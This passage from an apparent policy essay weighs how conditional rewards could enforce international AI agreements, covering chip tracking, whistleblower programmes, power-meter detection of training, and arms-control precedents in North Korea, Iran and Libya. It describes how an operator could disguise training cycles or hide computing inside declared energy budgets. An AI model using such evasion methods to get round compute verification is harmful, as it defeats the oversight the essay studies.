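A state can also look for the chips rather than the buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is fifty times the number the recipient has received in the chip case. A supplier that counts only its own shipments may therefore greatly underestimate how many chips the recipient has.

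Customs and bank records help to close this gap. Chip imports far beyond what a country's declared data centres need would be suspicious, and governments could require banks to report unusual purchases, as they already do for suspected money laundering. But these records depend on honest paperwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts chips with nuclear material, which is radioactive and can set off a detector at a border. Exporters can also require further checks. The United States already checks some buyers of defence equipment before and after shipment, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses ways to check where exported AI chips are, who uses them and for what. It notes that such checks detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. Detection may be enough for a supplier that can withhold the next shipment.

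Intelligence agencies can look for people as well as equipment. They might notice that a group of researchers has changed employer or that an unknown company is renting chips. They have found secret weapons programmes this way, but Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Published work is easier to follow. The IAEA already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear activity, and a government could do the same with AI papers and released models. A model that performed far better than its declared training could explain would be a reason to investigate. But by then the developer would have finished the training run, and a government that wanted the model for secret purposes would not publish it.

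### Insiders who talk

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites cannot, such as the purpose of a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with precedents, and ready to implement, but cautions that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 insiders has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a project with 20 has an 18 per cent chance. Real insiders do not act independently, because threats against their families can silence all of them together, so the 87 per cent figure is probably too high for a ruthless government. Even so, the calculation shows why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists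 small organisations as a way to avoid exposure.

Money can make insiders more willing to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their information, and according to Scher it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A funder could set aside part of an aid budget for such payments. This might produce more compliance than adding the same sum to the recipient government's reward for complying, because the reward needed to deter a breach falls as the chance of detection rises. The recipient government would probably regard the payments as bribes to its citizens, and it could stop employees from contacting anyone abroad. *Verification methods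 for international AI agreements* proposes regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these require the access that the funder was trying to do without.

### What goes on inside a known data centre

Outsiders who find a data centre still do not know what it is computing, as with the recipient's northern site in the chip case. Two studies from late 2026 test how much more they could learn from a power meter outside the operator's control. Somebody would have to install and guard the meter, so it is a small kind of inspection, but it would reveal much less than a visit.

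*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from a regular cycle in power use. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Serving customers produces no such regular cycle. The method tracks the cycle as it drifts, and in simulations it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator that disguised the cycle in the most effective way the study found could hide it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing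 to produce an equally good model.

These results are promising, but they come from simulated power readings, not a working data centre. The method detects a rhythm in those readings, so work other than training can trigger it if it has a similar cycle. Even with the low false-alarm rate, an honest site would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if a verifier repeated the day-long test throughout a year and the errors were independent. A funder should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, rather than stop the reward automatically.

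A meter is less useful for enforcing a training limit, which requires measuring how much computing took place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggested in 2024 that a data centre's energy use could give a reasonable approximation of its operations, but warned that coarse measurements might catch only large violations. The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy than expected and use the rest for hidden work, keeping the total consistent with what it declared.

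Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this into a bound. Leaving aside the energy for cooling and idle chips, hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity can be as large as

u × (c₂ − c₁) / c₀,

provided that it fits into the time the declared work leaves free. Here u is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, c₁ and c₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy costs of one declared operation, and c₀ is the lowest cost of a hidden one. If declared work takes up half the capacity, its cost per operation could be anywhere from 1 to 2 units, and a hidden operation costs at least 1, then the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to another half of the capacity.

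Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a worst-case bound on hidden work of 1.16 times the chips' capacity. The bound can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. It assumes the worst value of every quantity at once, which perhaps no real operator could achieve, but the study also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The 20,000 chips in the invented case have time for two and a half forbidden runs a year. If that counts as their capacity, 0.41 of it is just enough for one run. The bound fell to 0.059, far too little for a forbidden run, when the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions. The verifier would need much more access for this than a meter provides.

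### Activities with almost no outward sign

Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two well-documented models, which found that developers had made about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Some opportunities for detection remain. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a developer that wants to be sure of an idea needs more chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor in principle. Monitoring them would become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and there would be fewer people to interview or bribe.

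Developers may also split one training run across many sites. Rahman's modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that training spread over many small sites could exceed proposed limits, and he recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work in response. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers extending monitoring to smaller clusters, but acknowledges that this would make it harder and more intrusive. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. A chip counts towards the total wherever it is, as long as someone recorded it when it left the factory.

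Finally, a developer can keep a finished model for its own use. A government's weapons designers might consult the model every day, and from outside, the data centre would look like any other that serves customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* leaves detecting forbidden uses to future work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of a report by Scher and Thiergart, who both work there, describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult. It might be possible if developers kept the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, secure in a small number of data centres. An outsider would then need to monitor those data centres more closely than satellites allow.

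### What is ready and what needs years

Recent studies agree that verifying many AI agreements looks feasible, but the methods they consider ready mostly need either access or informants. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research and development, although they estimate that one design for a secure monitoring processor could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a cheat could probably get around devices in or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress. It lists satellite images as a supplement to these methods.

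Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They find that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would require special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to check the results in private. These are large investments for a government that hoped conditional payments would let it avoid verification. The 2026 studies add numbers but don't change this picture much. They suggest that power meters are better than previously thought at recognising training and worse at measuring hidden computing. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies the search for hidden sites as the part of verification most likely to fail as limits become stricter.

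### Which promises can a reward respond to?

A cap on large data centres is the AI commitment that most resembles the interwar limits on battleships. A funder can use its own satellites to watch for new sites above about 10 megawatts, check them against chip sales, and stop paying while a site is still under construction. It would miss some small sites and perhaps a well-hidden large one. But as with the slightly overweight warships, small violations would matter little if the cap were meant to prevent only the largest training runs. Conditional funding could work for such a cap without an outside inspector, as long as the gain from a concealed site was modest.

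Breaches of a cap on training runs are much harder to see, because the operator of a permitted data centre can break the cap without changing the building. The funder can make the cap easier to check by limiting the number of chips. In the invented case, a recipient with fewer than about 7,900 chips could not reach 10²⁶ operations within a year even if it used them for nothing else, so the funder would have to look only for extra chips. But the reward in that case is 5,000 chips a quarter, so the second shipment would take the recipient past that limit. To rely on counting chips, the funder would have to offer a different reward, such as electricity equipment or cash, and the recipient would have to accept less computing for harmless purposes too. If the recipient had more chips than the limit, the funder could adjust the reward only in response to breaches that a meter, an informant or an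 inspector revealed.

If an agreement requires safety tests, a funder can easily see whether a developer has published a test report, so a reward tied to publication would probably produce reports. But the report doesn't show whether the developer tested the same model that it later used, or tested it properly. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a comparison with nuclear treaties, which rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will not cause harm. If a developer releases a model publicly, the funder can run its own tests and compare the results with the report. For an unreleased model, the funder has to trust the developer or send someone with access.

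Some limits on how a model is used are easy to monitor from outside, while others are almost impossible to observe. If a company breaks a promise not to sell a model to the public, its customers will reveal the breach within days, and a cloud provider or government could withdraw a benefit just as quickly. Breaking a promise not to use the model for internal research or military planning leaves hardly any trace outside the organisation, so a funder that paid for such a promise would mostly be relying on an insider to reveal a breach. Inspectors may not be available in sensitive fields such as weapons either, since Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in mobile devices to meet severe political obstacles there.

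## What happened when arms control was tied to aid, fuel and sanctions relief?

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors if it stopped producing plutonium for bombs. The agreement resembles the invented chip case because the supplier made regular shipments of something valuable and could stop them after a breach. It also had an independent verifier, the IAEA, but its inspectors could watch only some of the places where North Korea might break its promises.

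### North Korea's freeze

The agreement grew out of a failed inspection. In 1992 North Korea reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel only once. IAEA inspectors concluded that it had done so several times since 1989, according to *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two further sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans it from having nuclear weapons.

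Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea was to get two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by 2003. It would also get oil until the first reactor was running. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, gives the amounts as 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver both. The American contribution came to $403.7 million between 1995 and 2003, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014). The reactors were far more expensive, with a budget of $4.6 billion, of which South Korea would pay 70 per cent, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. By the end of 2001, KEDO had spent more than $745 million in South Korean and Japanese loans on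 the project, and workers had only just begun digging the foundations (KEDO, 2002).

In return, North Korea froze five facilities: a small working reactor, two larger unfinished ones, a fuel factory and a plant for separating plutonium. The IAEA had not signed the agreement, but it monitored the freeze at the request of the UN Security Council. It kept inspectors in the country continuously, put seals and cameras on equipment, and carried out some inspections at less than an hour's notice. According to GAO, the IAEA was confident that operations and construction at all five had stopped.

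The inspectors were less sure about other terms. North Korea would not let them install instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made before. It claimed to have produced only half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for the other, and the IAEA couldn't rule out that more existed. North Korea replied that it did not have to answer questions about its past until much later. The agreement did put the stop to production first and postpone the full accounting until builders had finished a significant part of the reactor project, but the IAEA warned that the evidence might be lost by then.

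KEDO also had to monitor how the oil was used, since North Korea had promised to use it only for heating and electricity. It put flow meters in the seven plants that were allowed to burn the oil. Jones (1999), in *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework*, told Congress that the meters at the Pyongyang plant were out of action for nearly half of 1998. Those at Sonbong, which burned over half the oil, failed for more than three months in early 1999. During that time North Korea reported unusually high consumption, which returned to normal once the meters worked again. North Korean officials blamed a shortage of hydropower and a leaking storage pit. KEDO could check neither explanation because it had no meters on storage pits, railcars or pipelines. However, it found no sign of tampering and blamed the meter failures on erratic electricity.

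The State Department estimated that North Korea had misused perhaps 75,000 tonnes of oil, or 5 per cent of what had been delivered by then. It could accept this because heavy fuel oil has little use beyond heating and power generation. A funder that pays in chips would have more reason to worry if 5 per cent were misused.

The freeze probably achieved a great deal. *Nuclear Weapons*, an unclassified CIA estimate from late 2002, says that North Korea stopped producing plutonium in 1994. It estimates that the small reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year and the two unfinished ones about 275 together. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the frozen facilities could eventually have supplied material for more than 30 bombs a year. North Korea might never have finished the larger reactors, but in early 1995 the American defence secretary told Congress to expect their completion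 in 1995 and 1996.

### The programme outside the freeze

A state can also make a bomb from uranium by enriching it, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges, until it contains enough of the isotope that sustains an explosion. The CIA estimated that North Korea began working on a centrifuge programme in about 2000 and was seeking large quantities of materials for it by 2001. By late 2002 it was building a plant that might produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade.

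None of this happened at the five frozen facilities. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment by name and covered it only indirectly, through North Korea's promises to stay in the NPT and to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea. The United States asked for full inspections in August 2002, but *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) notes that the agreement did not require North Korea to accept them until the reactor project reached a milestone that was still about three years away.

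American intelligence agencies found the programme by following North Korea's purchases, a method that a funder without inspectors could also use. They had suspected it for several years but had no clear evidence of a centrifuge plant until shortly before the estimate. They had few informants, and a study published by the CIA quotes a former ambassador to South Korea who for that reason called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure in the history of American espionage".

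American suspicion of North Korea had little effect on payments to KEDO. From 1998 Congress required the president to certify progress in talks with North Korea before KEDO received American money. In March 2002 President Bush refused to certify that North Korea was fully complying, but he waived the requirement and the payments continued. In early October an American envoy, James Kelly, raised North Korea's enrichment programme in Pyongyang, and on 16 October Washington announced that North Korea had admitted to it. Oil & Gas Journal's *US continues North Korean fuel oil shipments* reported that the United States still let a cargo of 43,500 tonnes go ahead that week. On 14 November KEDO announced that it would suspend deliveries from December, and the last cargo arrived four days later.

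No neutral party had established what North Korea had done, or even what it had said. *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002) reports that Kelly had not presented his evidence to the North Koreans. North Korean officials told a journalist who visited afterwards that they had claimed only a right to possess nuclear weapons. The IAEA wrote to ask for clarification and got no reply. France praised the suspension of oil shipments, while Russia urged KEDO's members to keep meeting their commitments in full. North Korea, which had long complained about delays to the reactors, said the United States had wrecked the agreement by stopping the oil.

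North Korea then ended the part of the agreement that had worked. It announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors by the end of the month, and declared its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO had withheld the oil over enrichment, which the inspectors had never been able to monitor, and as a result they could no longer monitor the plutonium either. Tying several promises to a single reward has this serious drawback, because a funder that stops the reward after one breach releases the recipient from the other promises.

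The later agreements with North Korea had smaller stages. In February 2007 five governments offered up to a million tonnes of oil or its equivalent in other aid, with 50,000 tonnes for shutting down the main nuclear complex and the rest for disabling it and declaring all nuclear activities. North Korea got about 745,000 tonnes' worth before the talks collapsed. Japan sent nothing because of a separate dispute over citizens whom North Korea had abducted. The Congressional Research Service (2008) records that the United States had delivered all its promised 200,000 tonnes by mid-December 2008, just as talks stalled over how to verify the declaration. American technicians oversaw the disabling of equipment, and anyone on the site could see that it had been done, but checking whether the declaration was complete would have meant looking beyond that site. North Korea expelled inspectors again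 in April 2009 and tested a bomb in May.

In February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear and missile tests and readmit the IAEA, while the United States offered 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Within three weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch, although American officials had reportedly warned that a launch would break the deal. The United States suspended its side of the deal after the launch in April. The United States did not need inspectors to discover the breach, and it responded promptly, but the offer of food was not enough to prevent the launch.

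### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of that December let the American government spend up to $400 million from the defence budget to help secure and destroy them. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Most of the money went to American contractors and equipment, such as cranes for removing missiles and containers for transporting warheads, so little of it reached the recipients as cash.

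The act made aid conditional on the president certifying that a recipient was committed to, among other things, spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons, complying with arms control agreements, and helping the United States verify any destruction that American money paid for. The last commitment was comparatively easy to check. An American official could watch a crew cut up a missile or blow up a silo, and the programme eventually counted more than 7,500 deactivated warheads. But destroying one missile did not show that Russia had declared all its missiles or that it would not build another. For the largest weapons, the United States was already checking both with inspectors and satellites under separate arms control treaties.

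Compliance with other agreements was much harder to judge. In 2002 the Bush administration would not certify Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled until Congress authorised a waiver, which the president then used. The United States also used a waiver in the North Korean case that year, but for different reasons. In Russia, halting the programme would have left dangerous weapons in place, which would have harmed the United States too. Congress repealed the certification conditions in 2007.

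The agreements also gave the United States the right to audit how recipients used its aid. Auditors could check whether a crane was at the right shipyard, but they were less able to tell whether a project was still serving its purpose. The United States spent about $100 million on a Siberian plant to dispose of rocket fuel from scrapped missiles, and in early 2002 Russia revealed that it had already used the fuel for commercial space launches. The Pentagon's inspector general found that American officials had relied on Russian assurances without getting a firm commitment to supply the fuel. The United States also spent more than $300 million on a storehouse at Mayak in the Urals, which was meant to hold plutonium from dismantled weapons. The two governments couldn't agree on measurements that would confirm where the plutonium had come from without revealing secrets about weapon design, so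 an audit could confirm that the storehouse existed and what it cost, but not whether its contents had ever been in a warhead.

Ukraine's disarmament avoided most of these difficulties. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory to Russia. Within the first ten months Ukraine was to hand over at least 200, and Russia was to deliver nuclear power station fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia could count the warheads as they arrived and had records of what the Soviet army had deployed in Ukraine, so a missing one would have been obvious. Ukrainian observers could watch Russian technicians take the warheads apart. The two sides therefore didn't need an independent verifier to confirm each exchange, although Ukraine also joined the NPT and accepted IAEA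 safeguards. Ukraine wanted security too, but the assurances it received were much harder to enforce than a fuel delivery, as Russia's invasions later showed.

### Libya gives up its programmes

Libya announced in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its main reward was an end to its isolation. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in April 2004, removed further restrictions and unfroze assets that September, and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. The UN had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie airliner bombing and agreed to pay compensation.

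British and American teams did much of the initial checking. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents from Libya to Tennessee. The IAEA then reconstructed the history of the nuclear programme, which it had failed to notice even though Libya had been under its safeguards since 1980. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched Libya crush more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and inspected the mustard agent Libya had declared.

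Removing the equipment gave the funders more security than a freeze would have, because Libya could not restart centrifuges that were in Tennessee. They had less reason to be confident that Libya had declared everything. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new government declared another stock of mustard agent, including several hundred artillery shells. Gaddafi's government had kept it for years while receiving the reward. The independent inspectors and the American and British intelligence services had all missed it.

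Gaddafi also complained that he had got too little in return. In November 2009 his government abruptly stopped a Russian aircraft from collecting 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, which then sat in lightly guarded casks for a month. American diplomats reported that his son Saif linked the delay to disappointment over promised benefits. In March 2011, while NATO aircraft were bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the disarmament deal a trick to leave the country defenceless. The intervention had other causes, but a government considering a similar offer would notice that Libya's rewards had not included protection from the countries that provided them.

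### Iran and the release of frozen money

The agreements with Iran tied the reward to an independent verifier's findings more closely than any other. Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran could withdraw $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments over six months. It got part of the money only as it diluted its most highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA checked the dilution.

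The full agreement of July 2015 worked similarly on a larger scale. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The main American, European and UN nuclear sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed these steps. Iran then had to keep its stock of low-enriched uranium below 300 kilograms. It also had to let inspectors monitor its enrichment continuously and watch its centrifuge workshops for up to 20 years. To run a secret plant, Iran would therefore have had to hide the plant's supply chain too.

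The IAEA could detect even small excesses. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, by less than a tonne each time. The IAEA reported both breaches, Iran exported the excess, and the agreement continued. A funder relying on its own intelligence might have missed breaches this small, or treated an ambiguous estimate as grounds for ending the deal.

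On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and announced the return of American sanctions. The IAEA's director general said the next day that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, but accurate verification of Iran's compliance did not oblige the United States to continue sanctions relief. Trump objected mainly to the terms themselves, which let some limits expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Iran kept to the main limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps. It announced many of these steps beforehand, and the IAEA measured them. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

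Under the agreement, any party could complain of serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would then return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany began the process on 28 August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China did not accept that they were in force. The IAEA had established how much uranium Iran had enriched before the attacks, but the governments still disagreed over whether anyone was entitled to withdraw the sanctions relief.

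In *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Gibbons (2021) expects the collapse to make future deals harder because other states seeking weapons will not trust an agreement to last.

### Reactors in exchange for inspection

Ordinary trade in nuclear technology also makes a reward conditional on safeguards. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the resulting material is under IAEA safeguards. Since 1992 the main exporting states have also generally required a buyer to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. A state that wants a power reactor therefore has to let in the inspectors first. The exporter checks only whether the buyer has the necessary agreement with the IAEA, and leaves the agency the harder task of checking whether nuclear material has been diverted.

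*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and material from other sources, such as news reports and information that other states volunteer. The agency uses them to reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. An exporter could gather some of this information itself, but other exporters would be less likely to accept its conclusions.

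Supply conditions also secure stronger inspection, as long as the buyer can't find a less demanding seller. According to Gibbons, the United States and its allies largely require nuclear customers to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access to a country's facilities. She finds little evidence that Russia and China press theirs to do so. Egypt has refused to adopt the Protocol, yet both countries have agreed to help with its planned reactor at El Dabaa. Proposals to sell AI chips on similar terms would face the same problem if a rival exporter could supply chips of comparable quality.

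It is hard to say how many states accepted inspection because of the reward. Gibbons writes that interest in peaceful nuclear energy helped bring several states into the NPT in its early years. But a review for the Stanton Foundation describes an earlier model by Coe and Vaynman in which states join either willingly or under pressure from the superpowers. A state that never wanted a bomb gives up little by admitting inspectors, so we can learn little from its compliance about what a reward could persuade a more determined state to do.

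### Why deals come early or late

Nuclear deals are also hard to judge because governments don't offer them at random. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have modelled when deals occur. In their first model, one state works on a nuclear weapon while another watches with imperfect intelligence. If there is no deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Both progress and its discovery depend partly on luck, so the watching state may be surprised by a finished weapon, or may attack a programme that was not close to producing one, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

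They conclude that better monitoring may sometimes encourage proliferation. Presumably, a state that is confident it will detect another state's final steps towards a weapon can wait before responding, which makes the early steps safer for the other state. If so, when a funder improves its intelligence but offers no deal, more states could start programmes, even if fewer finish them.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) adds the possibility of a deal. Bas and Coe show that the two sides can agree only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other side believes the programme is close to success. The threat of sanctions deters the state from breaking an early deal, and the threat of immediate conflict deters it from breaking a late one. In between, the state has perhaps come too far for sanctions to deter it, while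 an attack is not yet urgent enough to be a believable threat. A late deal also has to be more generous, because the state is giving up something more valuable.

This generosity can prevent an earlier agreement. Suppose a state could accept a reward worth 3 now or continue its programme in the hope of a later deal worth 10. It thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching that deal and a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, an outcome worth −5. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so it refuses the early offer. The funder could raise that offer above 4, or make a generous late deal less likely, for example by passing a law against it. But a later government facing an almost finished weapon would be tempted to repeal the law. These numbers are illustrative. Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the record of deals over states' nuclear programmes and report that the record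 supports them.

The cases above fit the pattern fairly well. In 2015, American estimates put Iran two or three months from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and it got a large reward. North Korea in 1994 may already have had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, and the crisis had raised fears of war. Libya still had most of its centrifuge parts in boxes and received a smaller package. But Libya gave up its programme months after the United States invaded Iraq, so fear of military action may also have contributed. There have also been so few nuclear deals that changing a few judgements about what counts as early or late could change the result.

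In all these models, the timing of the reward depends on what the funder believes about the programme. A funder with poor information may offer a late reward for a programme that is barely under way, or a small one for a programme that is nearly finished. The funder therefore needs good intelligence before there is any agreement to verify.

### Did the rewards mostly buy verification?

In several of these cases, the recipient accepted inspection as well as restraint. The IAEA gained access to North Korea's frozen plants in exchange for oil, to Iran's centrifuge workshops in exchange for sanctions relief, and to most countries with civilian nuclear power through reactor sales. Nuclear supply conditions had little effect beyond securing inspection, since their main requirement is that the recipient accept safeguards. This is less true of the deals with North Korea and Iran, which also led North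 Korea to shut down a reactor and Iran to ship uranium out of the country. Inspectors confirmed these changes, but the changes were valuable in themselves, and Iran would have needed time to replace the uranium even if all the inspectors had left.

Ukraine is a better example of funding working without an independent verifier. It sent its warheads to Russia, which was supplying it with fuel, so Russia could confirm the handover itself. The United States used the same approach in 1994 when it bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. A funder can manage without an independent verifier if the recipient hands over the dangerous material and the funder knows how much there was to begin with. For AI, this would work for surplus chips, which a recipient could return or destroy in front of witnesses. It would not work for a trained model, because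 handing over one copy doesn't show that the recipient has kept no others.

South Korea is a more uncomfortable counterexample. In the mid-1970s it had a secret plan to develop nuclear weapons and was negotiating with France to buy a plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and to reconsider the wider alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. American intelligence and pressure on a visible purchase were enough to stop a project that could have supplied many bombs, even though no inspector had established that there was a weapons programme. But South Korea depended on American troops for its survival, so it risked losing something worth much more than any aid budget. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium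 in 2000. The threat had not prevented these laboratory experiments, and neither the agency nor, apparently, the United States had known about them for certain until South Korea adopted the Additional Protocol and had to declare such work.

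## What happened when peace settlements were tied to aid?

Enough civil wars have ended for researchers to compare them statistically, whereas there have been too few nuclear deals to learn much that way. A peace settlement typically commits a government and its former enemies to steps such as disarming, sharing power and holding elections. Each side has reason to fear that if it hands in its weapons, the other will cheat. Foreign governments often pledge money for rebuilding, and the United Nations may send a mission to monitor whether both sides keep their word.

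Reconstruction aid is always conditional in a crude sense, since donors would stop paying if the war resumed. Boyce (2003), in *Aid, Conditionality, and War Economies*, uses the term "peace conditionality" for the finer method of tying particular aid agreements to particular steps in the settlement. Settlements suit this method because the parties have already signed a list of commitments, so donors don't have to invent standards for judging them. But somebody still has to find out whether the parties have kept their commitments.

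### Incentives in United Nations missions

The most direct statistical evidence comes from Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* They collected new data on which UN peacekeeping missions between 1989 and 2012 used conditional incentives, which could be economic (such as aid), political or legal.

War was less likely to return where missions used these conditional incentives, whether or not the missions also had authority to use force. Matanock and Lichtenheld found that missions seldom used force and did not need it to keep the peace, although many scholars had thought that peacekeepers succeed mainly through military force.

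This seems to favour conditional funding, but the study looked at incentives that UN missions used, and such missions can also monitor the parties. *How Does International Intervention Work?* (Matanock 2017), an earlier summary of the research, describes the mechanism as monitoring together with incentives conditional on compliance. The study therefore seems to support combining incentives with outside monitoring, and it does not show whether incentives would have worked without it. Testing that would require comparing settlements in which donors relied on their own information with similar settlements in which they relied on the UN's.

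The UN chooses where to send missions, and it may favor the most difficult conflicts, which would make missions in general look less effective than they are. Officials may also have offered incentives mainly to parties that already wanted peace, which would exaggerate the incentives' effect. Matanock and Lichtenheld tried to reduce these biases by controlling for the differences between cases that they could observe, and the incentives were still associated with a lower risk of war. But researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, and it is hard to record how sincerely a rebel commander wants peace.

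### El Salvador and Mozambique

In January 1992 a peace accord ended twelve years of war between El Salvador's government and the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement that then gave up its weapons and became a political party. The government had promised a new civilian police force and a programme to give land to former fighters, but it did not provide enough money for either, and Boyce writes that these failures endangered the peace process. The UN-sponsored study that coined the term "peace conditionality" recommended that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Inter-American Development Bank use their loans to press the government to pay for what it had promised. An internal World Bank evaluation accepted that taxes and public spending were legitimate conditions in such a case, although Bank officials often object that their mandate rules out political considerations.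 Lenders already examine a government's budget, so they could see whether it had paid for the police and the land, but they could have learned much less from the budget about whether the new police treated former guerrillas fairly.

After Mozambique's 1992 peace agreement, a UN trust fund helped the rebel movement Renamo become a political party, on condition that it kept to the peace process. Donors usually give aid to governments, so rebels have nothing to lose when donors withdraw it. But Renamo risked losing its own funding, and a UN mission was in the country to see whether it was cooperating.

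### Visible breaches in Bosnia

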